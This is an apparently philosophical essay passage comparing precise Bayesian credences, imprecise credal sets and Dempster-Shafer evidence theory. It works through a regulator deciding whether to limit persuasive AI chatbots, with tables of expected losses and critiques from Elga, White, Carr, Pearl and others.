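Neither Dutch books nor Savage's theorem can show that a particular credence is accurate. One official might put the probability of "spreading" at 0.05 and another at 0.9. If each gives "contained" the remaining probability, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from either of them. But suppose the evidence best supports 0.2. At that probability, the first official's choice to set no limit has an expected loss of 20 units, and the second's choice to impose the cap has an expected loss of 25. Both officials are consistent, but both have chosen worse than the conditional limit, which has an expected loss of 12.8.

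Savage recognised a related weakness in his theory, which could not represent the difference between probabilities people feel "sure" of and those they feel "unsure" of. Ellsberg thought that people could combine all their evidence into a best estimate and still ask how much that estimate was worth. If the regulator puts the probability at 0.2, her expected losses are the same whether she relied on ten field experiments or an afternoon of guesswork.

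Bayesians reply that evidence soon corrects a poor starting point. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, tested this by having computer players bet on coins of unknown bias. In each game the players saw four more tosses, then either bet on heads or tails at randomly chosen odds or declined to bet. One player started with a single probability distribution that treated every possible bias as equally likely. Nine others started with a range of distributions and used different rules for choosing.

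The player with the single probability distribution made significantly more money on average than its rivals over 1,000 games for each of five biases. It was also better at avoiding net losses, because it learned faster from small samples. The others more often bet wrongly or missed good bets by abstaining. This suggests that refusing to commit to one probability is not always the cautious choice.

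Those players saw thousands of tosses of the same kind. The regulator may decide on a limit after one or two field experiments and wait years to learn whether opinion has shifted, so her choice will depend much more on the credence she started with.

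## Using a set of probabilities instead of one

The regulator may not want to commit to a single starting credence if so much depends on it. Suppose her advisers have argued about repeated conversations, rival messages and how often people pass on their opinions, and can defend any probability of "spreading" from 0.02 to 0.40. Under the theory of imprecise probability, she keeps the whole range instead of picking one number. The range is enough to rule out the strict cap, but she also has to decide how to use it to choose between no limit and the conditional limit.

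### Credal sets

The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "credal set" for a set of probability distributions that represents one person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee. Each member has a precise probability for everything, and the person holds only the opinions that all the members share. James Joyce, a leading defender of credal sets, popularised the comparison and credited it to Adam Elga, who argues against credal sets.

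The lower probability of a claim is the smallest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For "spreading" these are 0.02 and 0.40. The figures for "contained" follow from them:

upper probability of a claim = 1 − lower probability of its opposite

"Contained" therefore has a lower probability of 0.60 and an upper probability of 0.98. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell one. The official who would pay at most 10 cents for the ticket and sell it for at least 30 cents has a lower probability of 0.1 and an upper probability of 0.3.

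The two bounds leave out some of what the regulator believes. Any member of the set that gives "spreading" 0.40 gives "contained" 0.60, but someone who saw only the two intervals might combine 0.40 with 0.98. Calculations should therefore use the whole set.

A person may give a range of probabilities for two different reasons. She may have an exact credence that she can't measure well, or she may know her own mind perfectly but not have settled on any number. Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, accused Bayesians of confusing the two. Bayesians can accept a badly measured credence, but an unsettled one conflicts with Savage's completeness axiom.

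An unsettled regulator isn't indifferent between her options. If she were indifferent between no limit and the conditional limit, making safeguards slightly cheaper would make her prefer the conditional limit. If she can't rank them, she may still be unable to after a small saving.

### Where the range comes from

Joyce would include every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out. One of his examples is a coin from a factory that can give coins any bias. A Bayesian who knows nothing else about the coin may treat every bias as equally likely. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) quotes Joyce's objection that she must then give a probability of exactly 17/101 to seeing fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses. That is slightly more than one in six, so she has to prefer a bet on this result to a bet that a fair die will land on one. Joyce doubts that anyone who knows so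 little about the coin has grounds for that preference.

The rough assessment of persuasion has the same weakness. When persuasion between people tripled the shift, two neutral-looking assumptions gave probabilities of 1.4 and 12 per cent, and a credal set can include both.

Disagreement between experts also produces a range of probabilities, and averaging their opinions can distort them. Suppose two advisers agree that how long a persuasive effect lasts is independent of how much rival messages cancel it. One gives a probability of 1/3 to the effect lasting long enough to matter and 1/3 to rival messages being weak. The other gives 2/3 to each. If the regulator averages the two opinions, each condition gets a probability of 1/2, and both together get 5/18, the average of 1/9 and 4/9. If the conditions were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. The average therefore implies a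 connection that neither adviser believes in, whereas a credal set containing both opinions preserves their agreement.

Even precise probabilities lead to a range if nobody knows how two events are related:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If a chatbot has a 0.6 chance of keeping most of the persuasive effect it had in the laboratory and a 0.5 chance of facing weak rivals, the chance of both could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.3, which is the chance of both only if the events are independent.

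### Learning from evidence

To update a credal set, the regulator applies Bayes' rule to each member separately. The earlier field study has an 80 per cent chance of an alarm in the spreading state and a 10 per cent chance in the contained state. An alarm would raise her lowest probability of spreading from 0.02 to 0.14 and her highest from 0.40 to 0.84. Without an alarm, they would fall to 0.005 and 0.13. Her range can thus widen after an informative study, because an alarm raises middling probabilities much more than very low ones.

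If she started with every probability from 0 to 1, she would learn nothing. Whatever the study found, 0 would stay at 0, 1 would stay at 1, and the probabilities in between would still cover the whole range. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley accepted it as the natural result of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that people can still learn from ranges that stop short of 0 and 1.

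Wide ranges have a drawback even when they allow learning. Radzvilas and colleagues argue that a narrower set would have improved the imprecise players' results in the betting games described earlier, but would have represented their ignorance less faithfully. They call this tradeoff the ambiguity dilemma.

### Three rules for choosing

Each of the regulator's expected losses (100*p*, 6 + 34*p* and 25) is linear in her credence *p*, so she can find its highest and lowest values by checking only the two ends of her range.

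| Option | Expected loss at 0.02 | Expected loss at 0.40 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No limit | 2.0 | 40.0 |
| Conditional limit | 6.7 | 19.6 |
| Strict cap | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied a rule that selects the option whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest. The worst expected losses are 40, 19.6 and 25, so the regulator chooses the conditional limit. The rule is the same as minimising expected loss if her set contains a single probability, and the same as minimax loss, which would lead her to choose the cap, if it contains every probability from 0 to 1.

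The rule also accounts for the common choices in Ellsberg's urn problem, which no precise probabilities fit. People tend to bet on red rather than black, and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". The bets they choose have known chances of winning, and the bets they reject have lower chances in the worst case.

In the regulator's table, though, the lower end of the range doesn't affect the rule's result. The regulator would choose the conditional limit whether her range ran from 0.02 to 0.40 or from 0.39 to 0.40, just as a Bayesian with a credence of 0.40 would.

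Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the lowest expected loss under at least one probability in the set. Having no limit is best at 0.02 and the conditional limit is best at 0.40, so she may choose either. The cap is best only above 0.559, so the rule does not permit it.

A third rule, maximality, excludes an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability in the set. Here it excludes the cap, because the conditional limit is better throughout the range. It keeps both the conditional limit and no limit, because neither is always better than the other. E-admissibility gives the same answer.

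The two rules can give different results for a compromise option. Suppose the regulator could instead require just a warning notice, with a loss of 4 units in the contained state and 64 in the spreading state. The notice is better than no limit when her credence is above 0.1 and better than the conditional limit when it is below about 0.077. No credence meets both conditions, so the notice is never the best of the three options, and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because no single option beats it at every credence in her set.

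A lottery between no limit and the conditional limit would always beat the notice. With a one-in-three chance of no limit and a two-in-three chance of the conditional limit, the average loss would be 4 units in the contained state and 60 in the spreading state. Under maximality, she should then reject the notice too. But few governments would choose a law by lottery, so the rules may still disagree in practice.

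### What to do with a tie

E-admissibility and maximality leave the regulator with two permissible options. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) reports that Levi adds a second step for such cases, in which the person applies further conditions that depend on her values. If the regulator cares most about security, she can compare the worst expected losses of the two options and choose the conditional limit.

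She could also use considerations that her table leaves out. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) recommends judging options by their total consequences only as far as the evidence allows, and then turning to other reasons. She might favour no limit because the state needs a strong justification for restricting speech, or the conditional limit because the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Either reason is more open to public debate than a probability she picked arbitrarily.

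If she can wait, she can look for evidence that would break the tie. Suppose she could repeat the field study independently once or twice, and her advisers agree on its error rates.

| Result | Range for "spreading" | Permissible under E-admissibility |
|---|---:|---|
| No study | 0.02–0.40 | No limit, conditional limit |
| One study, alarm | 0.14–0.84 | Conditional limit, strict cap |
| One study, no alarm | 0.005–0.13 | No limit, conditional limit |
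| Two studies, both alarms | 0.57–0.98 | Strict cap |
| Two studies, no alarms | 0.001–0.03 | No limit |

It takes two studies that agree to settle the matter. But studies like these could never leave the conditional limit as the only permissible option. Each result multiplies the odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), for every probability in the set by the same amount, so the highest odds always remain about 33 times the lowest. The conditional limit is best over a band in which the highest odds are only about 13 times the lowest, so the set is always too wide to fit inside that band. To single out the conditional limit, her advisers would have to resolve some of their disagreement and narrow the set.

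### Elga's bets

A regulator who treats a tie as a free choice might set no limit this year and a conditional limit next year without having learned anything. Elga thinks this freedom shows that perfectly rational people always have precise credences.

He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim, such as rain tomorrow, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Suppose her credence in the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Her expected result then ranges from a $12.50 gain to a $5 loss on A, and from a $7.50 loss to a $10 gain on B. E-admissibility and maximality let her refuse each bet. But if she refuses both, she gains nothing, while accepting both would guarantee her $5. Someone with a precise credence always accepts at least one of the bets, because she accepts A if her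 credence is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4.

Governments could make a similar mistake with two programmes. Suppose expanding chatbots in public services gains 3 units if the danger is contained and loses 12 if it is spreading. Teaching people to resist AI persuasion loses 2 units if the danger is contained and gains 13 if it is spreading. Together the programmes gain one unit in either state. If the regulator's probability that the danger is spreading ranges from 0.02 to 0.40, she may reject each programme when she considers it alone, and so miss the certain gain.

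Elga rejects several ways out:

- **Using the midpoint of the range.** The person would treat 0.1 to 0.8 as 0.45 and value a $100 ticket at exactly $45. Elga asks why evidence too vague to justify a precise credence would justify such a precise price.
- **Narrowing the range after each choice.** Someone who chose to wear a rain poncho would become more confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.
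- **Planning ahead.** Someone who refused A would plan to accept B. But if she cares only about money, Elga argues, B has the same consequences for her whether or not she was offered A, so her plan gives her no reason to treat it differently.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that his argument fails against the worst-expected-loss rule if the person thinks ahead. Once she has accepted A, accepting B removes the chance of a loss and guarantees her $5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and gain nothing. She therefore accepts both. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (Chandler, 2014) also defended imprecise credences against Elga.

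Others dispute whether refusing both bets is so bad. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept rules that permit refusing both bets but don't require it. But the problem may return in more complex cases. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, found an acceptable rule that handles Elga's bets, then built a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid.

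Elga's argument is about perfectly rational people who lose nothing by breaking a plan. A government does lose something when it breaks one, because companies invest on the basis of its rules. It also knows about many of its decisions in advance and can consider them together. If the regulator compares choosing both programmes with choosing neither, choosing both comes out better under every probability in her set.

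### White's coin

Roger White's objection concerns learning. In his example, someone who knows whether a claim is true paints over the markings on a fair coin. He writes the true answer, either the claim or its denial, on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. Then he tosses the coin, and you see it land with the claim facing up.

Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 0.5. Now you know that the coin shows heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads should equal your credence in the claim. If your credence in the claim ranged from 0 to 1, your credence in heads now does too. The same happens if the denial lands facing up. Philosophers call this widening "dilation". With the regulator's range for "spreading", her credence in heads would go from 0.5 to between 0.02 and 0.40 if the claim landed facing up, and to between 0.60 and 0.98 if its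 denial did.

White finds it absurd that seeing a claim you know nothing about should make you less certain about a fair coin. He also argues that dilation conflicts with the Reflection Principle, under which your present credences should match those you expect to have later. If you know that your credence in heads will soon range from 0 to 1 whatever you see, it should already have that range. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining this principle with Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs. He concludes that Joyce's supporters must either reject the principle or admit that the credences in White's case should be precise.

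Joyce's supporters can reply that the toss is informative for almost every member of the committee. After one result, members who are confident of the claim take it as evidence for heads, while members who doubt the claim take it as evidence for tails. Neither group is unreasonable, and each member's present credence matches its expected future credence. The other result reverses which members become confident of heads and which become confident of tails, so the two results leave you with different sets, even though both give the interval from 0 to 1.

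This explains dilation, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Before seeing the coin, you expect to gain 10 cents by buying. After seeing it, you might expect to lose the full 40 cents, so under the worst-expected-loss rule you refuse. You know in advance that you will refuse whichever side you see, so you would pay up to 10 cents to avoid looking. Elga acknowledges that the rule that escapes his bets has the same problem.

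A regulator could face something similar if her advisers disagree about what a study means. A poll might show that people who consult a chatbot have moved towards its position. One adviser would attribute that to persuasion, while another would say that people chose a chatbot they already agreed with. Before paying for the study, she should ask her advisers how they would interpret each possible result.

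### Scoring a range

Forecasters are usually scored for accuracy. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone with a credence of 0.3 expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.3 and 0.25 if she reports 0.5. This scoring rule is strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score only when they report what they believe.

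No such rule exists for sets of probabilities if the score has to be a single number. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a slightly more general version of this result against Joyce, who holds both that accuracy makes credences rational and that people should have sets of them. They argue that he can't keep both views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also propose a weaker property that a score for sets can satisfy.

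The regulator therefore can't rely on a single accuracy score to make advisers report their ranges honestly. If she rewards them for never being wrong, they can always answer "0 to 1". If she penalises wide ranges, they may claim more precision than they have. She can still score their best guesses and check whether their ranges for measurable quantities, such as the laboratory-to-field discount, contain the figure a later study finds.

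### Are the bounds arbitrary too?

Carr objects to the view that vague evidence requires imprecise credences. If the evidence can't justify a credence of exactly 0.20, it is hard to see how it could justify a range that ends at 0.40 instead of 0.41.

Carr considers three replies that defenders of ranges could give. They could say that several ranges are acceptable, but a Bayesian can equally say that several precise credences are. They could use the range from 0 to 1 whenever they don't know the objective chance, but then nearly all their uncertain beliefs would have that range. Or they could give some probabilities more weight than others, so that the range has no sharp edges. Carr thinks this is their best reply, but that it turns their view into a Bayesian one, because the weights look just like credences about which probability the evidence supports.

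Suppose the regulator gives a weight of 0.5 to a probability of 0.02, 0.3 to 0.10 and 0.2 to 0.40. The weighted average is:

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12

That is a single probability, and at 0.12 the conditional limit is best. Carr prefers to say openly that the regulator has a precise credence but is unsure whether it is the right one.

Carr also denies that having a precise credence means claiming too much knowledge. Someone can give heads a probability of 0.5 while admitting that she has no idea how the coin is biased. If the coin then lands heads three times, she will raise her credence in heads a lot, whereas someone who knows the coin is fair will stay at 0.5.

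Carr is right that the bounds are partly arbitrary, but their exact values often matter less than the exact value of a single credence. Under E-admissibility, the regulator has the same two options for any lower bound below 0.091 and any upper bound between 0.091 and 0.559. If she had to pick one credence, she would set no limit at 0.08 and choose the conditional limit at 0.10. The exact value of a bound would matter just as much if it were close to a threshold.

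Another argument for ranges doesn't depend on vague evidence. *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision* (2015), a paper in the journal Ergo, considers problems that no method of forming beliefs seems likely to solve. A Bayesian with precise credences must be certain, before she starts on such a problem, that she will get it right. The paper argues that imprecise Bayesians can avoid this overconfidence. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, combines the two approaches by treating precise and imprecise probabilities as different aspects of a vague credence.

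### DiGiovanni and his critics

In January 2025 DiGiovanni argued against precise best guesses, writing for people who choose charities and careers for their effects on the distant future. His main example is whether a pause in AI development would make a global catastrophe more or less likely. A pause could give safety researchers time to catch up, but it could also hold back careful developers while reckless ones carry on. Someone who has weighed both possibilities might say "less likely" if forced to guess, but DiGiovanni argues that a forced guess need not be what she believes. He isn't confident that this question calls for suspending judgement.

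He admits that any exact range is partly arbitrary, but thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. He rejects weights of the kind Carr describes because people may be just as unable to settle on weights as on a single probability. Averaging would then hide that they had no good reason for the weights they used.

Another objection is that precise forecasts of world events do better than chance, so people should trust their best guesses. DiGiovanni replies that someone who reports a range isn't guessing at random, and that success in geopolitics doesn't show how precise people should be about the far future, where nobody has a track record. The second point is weaker for AI persuasion, because field experiments could give forecasters a track record.

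Critics also complain that maximality permits too much. In 2020 Mogensen compared a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to sick children. Bed nets might increase population growth, which could affect resources, wild animals and technology for centuries. Some plausible probabilities favour the bed nets and others favour the wishes, so under maximality a donor who cares equally about everyone, now and in the future, may choose either charity. The same year, Thorstad and Mogensen treated that result as a reason to reject indeterminate beliefs.

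DiGiovanni instead attributes the problem to how ambitious the goal is. Maximality doesn't permit someone who wants to avoid injury to walk blindly into traffic, because staying on the pavement is safer under every plausible probability. He adds that an unwelcome conclusion about charity is a poor reason to change one's beliefs about the facts, and that a donor can still choose on other moral grounds.

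Grilo (2026) used Elga's paper to answer a later argument by DiGiovanni, who had concluded that people who care impartially about all consequences have no justification for preferring any action over another. Grilo's post, published on 10 July 2026, borrows the paper's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. He agrees with Elga that credences should be precise, so he isn't worried by a conclusion that depends on imprecise ones. This reply is weaker than it first appears, given Elga's correction, which the post links to, because at least one rule for imprecise credences survives Elga's betting argument. That rule has its own fault, since it can lead people to pay to avoid information.

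The regulator's problem is easier than the donor's, because she has only three options and can test parts of the chain that leads to harm. But her set doesn't distinguish well-supported probabilities from poorly supported ones. If ten field experiments supported a credence near 0.05 and one adviser insisted on 0.40 because of a hunch, judging options by their worst expected loss would still lead her to act on the hunch. She could leave the adviser's figure out, or use nested sets ordered by how much confidence she has in each.

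## Measuring the strength of evidence separately from probability

In his May 2026 brief for CSET, Lohn proposes another way to tell well-supported probabilities from hunches. Policymakers would still ask experts how likely a danger is, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two ratings of evidence can add up to less than 1, and the difference represents ignorance.

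### The half-seen die

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a star only to degree 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so a star is plausible to degree 4/6.

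Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility. He records the evidence as a triplet (C, N, I), where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The die's triplet is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6), and the other measures follow from it:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

If there is no ignorance, all three are the same number.

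The mathematics comes from evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer expanded in 1976. According to Sentz and Ferson's *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002), its main innovation is that analysts can give weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. For the three unseen sides, an analyst can put a weight of 3/6 on "star or blank" without guessing how many of them have stars.

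The theory is most useful when the evidence concerns the reliability of a source. In another of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80 per cent reliable accuses a man of murder. The accusation justifies a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

### Equal Belief behind a 250-fold gap

Experts who state the same probability may differ greatly in how much evidence they think they have. One who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0.25 could have the triplet (0.25, 0.75, 0). She thinks she knows everything relevant, so her Plausibility for catastrophe is only 0.25. Another expert with the same probability could have the triplet (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). He has almost no evidence either way, so his Plausibility for catastrophe is 0.997.

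Lohn applies this to the sceptical and concerned forecasters whose typical estimates of AI catastrophe were 250 times apart. He shows that both groups could have the same Belief:

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

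With these triplets, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they didn't know.

Lohn chose the triplets to show what is mathematically possible, and he doubts they describe the real forecasters. The concerned group thought it significant that more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Those reasons suggest that the groups also differed in Belief. Nobody had asked either group how much it thought it didn't know, so the true triplets are unavailable.

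### Combining two experts

Lohn then imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident that a catastrophe will happen. If each is certain about the rest, their triplets are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.20, 0.80, 0). To combine them, an analyst multiplies the parts of one triplet by the parts of the other:

- both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both expect no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
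- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and divides the other results by 1 − 0.29, which gives (0.042, 0.958, 0). Under Ron Yager's rule, she counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives (0.03, 0.68, 0.29). Belief in catastrophe is low in both cases, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.042 under Dempster's rule and 0.32 under Yager's.

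The two experts' estimates of 15 and 20 per cent combine to give 4.2 per cent because both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Each has strong evidence against catastrophe, so together they have even more. If they have read the same studies, though, the rules count the same evidence twice. For that situation Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, in which the analyst takes the geometric average of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here that gives a probability of about 17 per cent.

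If two advisers put "spreading" at 0.15 and 0.20, the regulator would set no limit under Dempster's rule but would choose the conditional limit under logarithmic pooling. Her advisers have probably all read the same few persuasion experiments, so pooling is the better choice.

The result also depends on what the experts mean by the other 85 and 80 per cent. If they mean that they don't know, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1, whichever rule the analyst uses. If she treats those percentages as belief that there will be no catastrophe, but considers each expert only 30 per cent reliable, Belief in catastrophe is about 0.08. The same two statements can therefore produce a Belief of 0.03 or 0.32, so an analyst shouldn't build triplets from probabilities that experts have already published.

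### Zadeh's paradox

Dempster's rule can fail badly when experts disagree strongly. Sentz and Ferson recount an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, in which two doctors examine the same patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99, the other gives concussion 0.99, and both give a brain tumour 0.01. A tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is the degree of conflict between their reports. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, so the tumour becomes certain. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour a probability of one in a million.

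A regulator could face this problem after an election. One analyst might be 99 per cent sure that the main cause of a shift in opinion was the economy, and another 99 per cent sure that it was a scandal. If each gave the remaining 1 per cent to chatbots, combining their judgements with the rule would put the probability that chatbots were the main cause at 100 per cent.

Yager's rule avoids this result, but it gives the tumour a Plausibility of 1, although each doctor had almost ruled it out. The tumour's Belief is only 0.0001, and the rule assigns the other 0.9999 to ignorance, which counts towards Plausibility.

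Allowing for error by the doctors works better. Shafer proposed reducing each source's weight according to its reliability before combining the sources. If each doctor is 99 per cent reliable, Dempster's rule gives the tumour a Belief of only 0.015 and meningitis and concussion 0.49 each, which removes the paradox. *DSmT*, a paper on a rival theory, criticises an earlier defender of Dempster's rule for solving a modified example and leaving the original open. The same criticism applies here, but no real adviser is infallible, so the modified example is closer to the regulator's situation.

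Lohn acknowledges these paradoxes and accepts that no rule for combining evidence is always best. He also concedes that experts may judge the strength of evidence less accurately than they judge probability, because they have had more practice with probability. Both judgments are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". He recommends his method mainly because it helps people think and communicate about risk.

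### Pearl's objections

Lohn supports evidence theory by quoting the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote that it offers a "rich language" for describing evidence. But Pearl went on to say that the available methods for combining evidence can't make use of this richness, and most of his paper, *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), is critical.

His main complaint is that Belief measures how likely the evidence is to prove a claim, when people usually want to know how likely the claim is to be true. An engineer repairing a circuit cares whether a component is faulty, even if she could never prove it.

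In Pearl's example of the consequences, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a coin, so Paul has a 50 per cent chance of winning. But Paul's Belief that he will win is 0, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. Learning the filling would raise his Belief to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief might therefore pay to find out the filling, although knowing it doesn't change the chance of winning. A regulator could make the same mistake by paying for a study that would raise her Belief in "spreading", whatever the result.

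Pearl also denies that the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. In one of his examples, one of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. A jailer who knows the answer tells the first prisoner that the second is innocent. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The chance that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 for both Belief and Plausibility, so there is no gap even though nobody knows how the jailer would choose.

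Much of the regulator's knowledge takes the form of if-then statements, which cause a further problem. Her advisers might be 0.9 certain that opinion will stay put if rival campaigns respond, and 0.7 certain if they don't. Intuitively, she should be at least 0.7 certain overall, but Pearl shows that the usual way of encoding such statements gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

These are good reasons not to base decisions directly on Belief, but they are weaker objections to Lohn's two extra questions. Pearl notes that someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20 per cent sure" expects listeners to become more confident of the claim. People already talk about evidence in this way, and he suggests translating such statements into a form Bayesians can use.

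### The regulator's triplet

The regulator's advisers might summarise the evidence on "spreading" as (0.02, 0.60, 0.38), meaning 0.02 for, 0.60 against and 0.38 ignorance. The Belief in spreading is then 0.02 and its Plausibility is 0.40, the same as the ends of the range the regulator used earlier. To calculate an expected loss, she has to decide how to treat the 0.38 of ignorance.

| Treatment of ignorance | Probability of "spreading" | Expected loss with no limit | Expected loss with conditional limit |
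|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lohn's conversion | 0.03 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Split evenly between the states | 0.21 | 21.0 | 13.1 |
| Pearl's translation, starting from 0.5 | 0.29 | 29.0 | 15.9 |

The strict cap loses 25 units in every row. Having no limit is therefore best under Lohn's conversion, and the conditional limit is best under the other two.

Lohn's conversion leaves out ignorance, which has the same effect as dividing it in the same proportion as the evidence. For the die, this assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. A similar assumption is harder to defend for persuasion, because researchers have mostly studied single conversations and the unanswered questions concern repeated use and rival messages. The conversion also gives too much weight to tiny amounts of evidence. A triplet of (0.001, 0, 0.999) describes almost total ignorance, but it converts to a probability of 0.001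 ÷ 0.001 = 1.

Splitting ignorance evenly has a different weakness, because the result depends on how the regulator defines the states. If the regulator divided "spreading" into a moderate state and a severe one, an even split would give those two states together two-thirds of the ignorance instead of half.

In Pearl's translation, each state's score is the total weight compatible with it, which is 0.02 + 0.38 = 0.40 for "spreading" and 0.60 + 0.38 = 0.98 for "contained". The regulator uses these scores to update her starting probability of "spreading". If she started at 0.5, she ends at 0.29, but if she started at 0.1, she ends at 0.04 and sets no limit. She therefore still needs a starting probability, which she had hoped to avoid.

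The triplet narrows the question to how much of the ignorance she should assign to "spreading". If she assigns more than about 19 per cent, the conditional limit becomes the best option. Even if she assigned all of it, the probability of "spreading" would be 0.40, too low to justify the strict cap. She can therefore ask her advisers whether they would assign at least a fifth of the ignorance to "spreading".

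### Counting bad possibilities more heavily

Economists have also tried building a dislike of weak evidence into the decision rule. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) describes a person who considers several probabilities possible and gives each a weight. She works out the expected result of an option under each probability, transforms those results so that bad ones count for more, and averages them using the weights. Economists call this smooth ambiguity aversion. The weights represent how uncertain she is, and the transformation represents how much she dislikes that uncertainty.

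For losses, one simple transformation is to square them. The regulator might give equal weight to a probability of 0.01 and a probability of 0.13:

| Option | Expected loss at 0.01 | Expected loss at 0.13 | Average | Average of squares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No limit | 1.0 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 85.0 |
| Conditional limit | 6.3 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 74.4 |
| Strict cap | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 625.0 |

Setting no limit has the lowest average loss, so a Bayesian who averaged the two probabilities to get 0.07 would choose it. If the regulator squares the expected losses before averaging them, the conditional limit does better because its expected loss varies less between the two probabilities. If ten field experiments had established a probability of 0.07, the expected losses would be 7.0 with no limit and 8.4 with the conditional limit, and she would still prefer no limit after squaring them. The rule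 therefore distinguishes a well-supported 0.07 from one that averages two very different guesses.

Her choice depends on how much she dislikes uncertainty and on the weights she uses. She would go back to preferring no limit if she raised the losses to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring them, or if she gave the higher probability a weight below about 0.39. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill share DiGiovanni's doubt that people can settle on such weights.

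Evidence can sometimes help set the weights. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the smooth model from rules about a person's preferences and studies the case in which that person believes data could reveal the true probabilities. That belief is reasonable for a quantity researchers can measure repeatedly, such as how much of the laboratory effect remains in ordinary use, but less so for a lasting shift in a whole population, which either happens or doesn't.

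### Wider ranges for higher stakes

Some methods describe the strength of evidence in words. Wilson and colleagues recommend rating the knowledge behind a probability as strong, moderate or weak. A careful assessment can still get a weak rating if little data was available. The IPCC uses five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. For example, it has reported with medium confidence that 1983–2012 was "likely" (a probability of at least 66 per cent) the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere.

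To use ratings like these, policymakers need a way to connect them to decisions. Brian Hill's confidence approach, which Bradley and colleagues apply to the IPCC's findings, does this by taking the stakes into account. Building a nuclear plant near a town and riding a bus without a ticket can both carry a small chance of a bad outcome. Suppose that chance is the same for both, but every gain and loss from the plant is 100,000 times larger than for the bus ride. Minimizing expected loss would recommend the same choice in both cases, but Hill thinks it is reasonable to be more careful about the plant.

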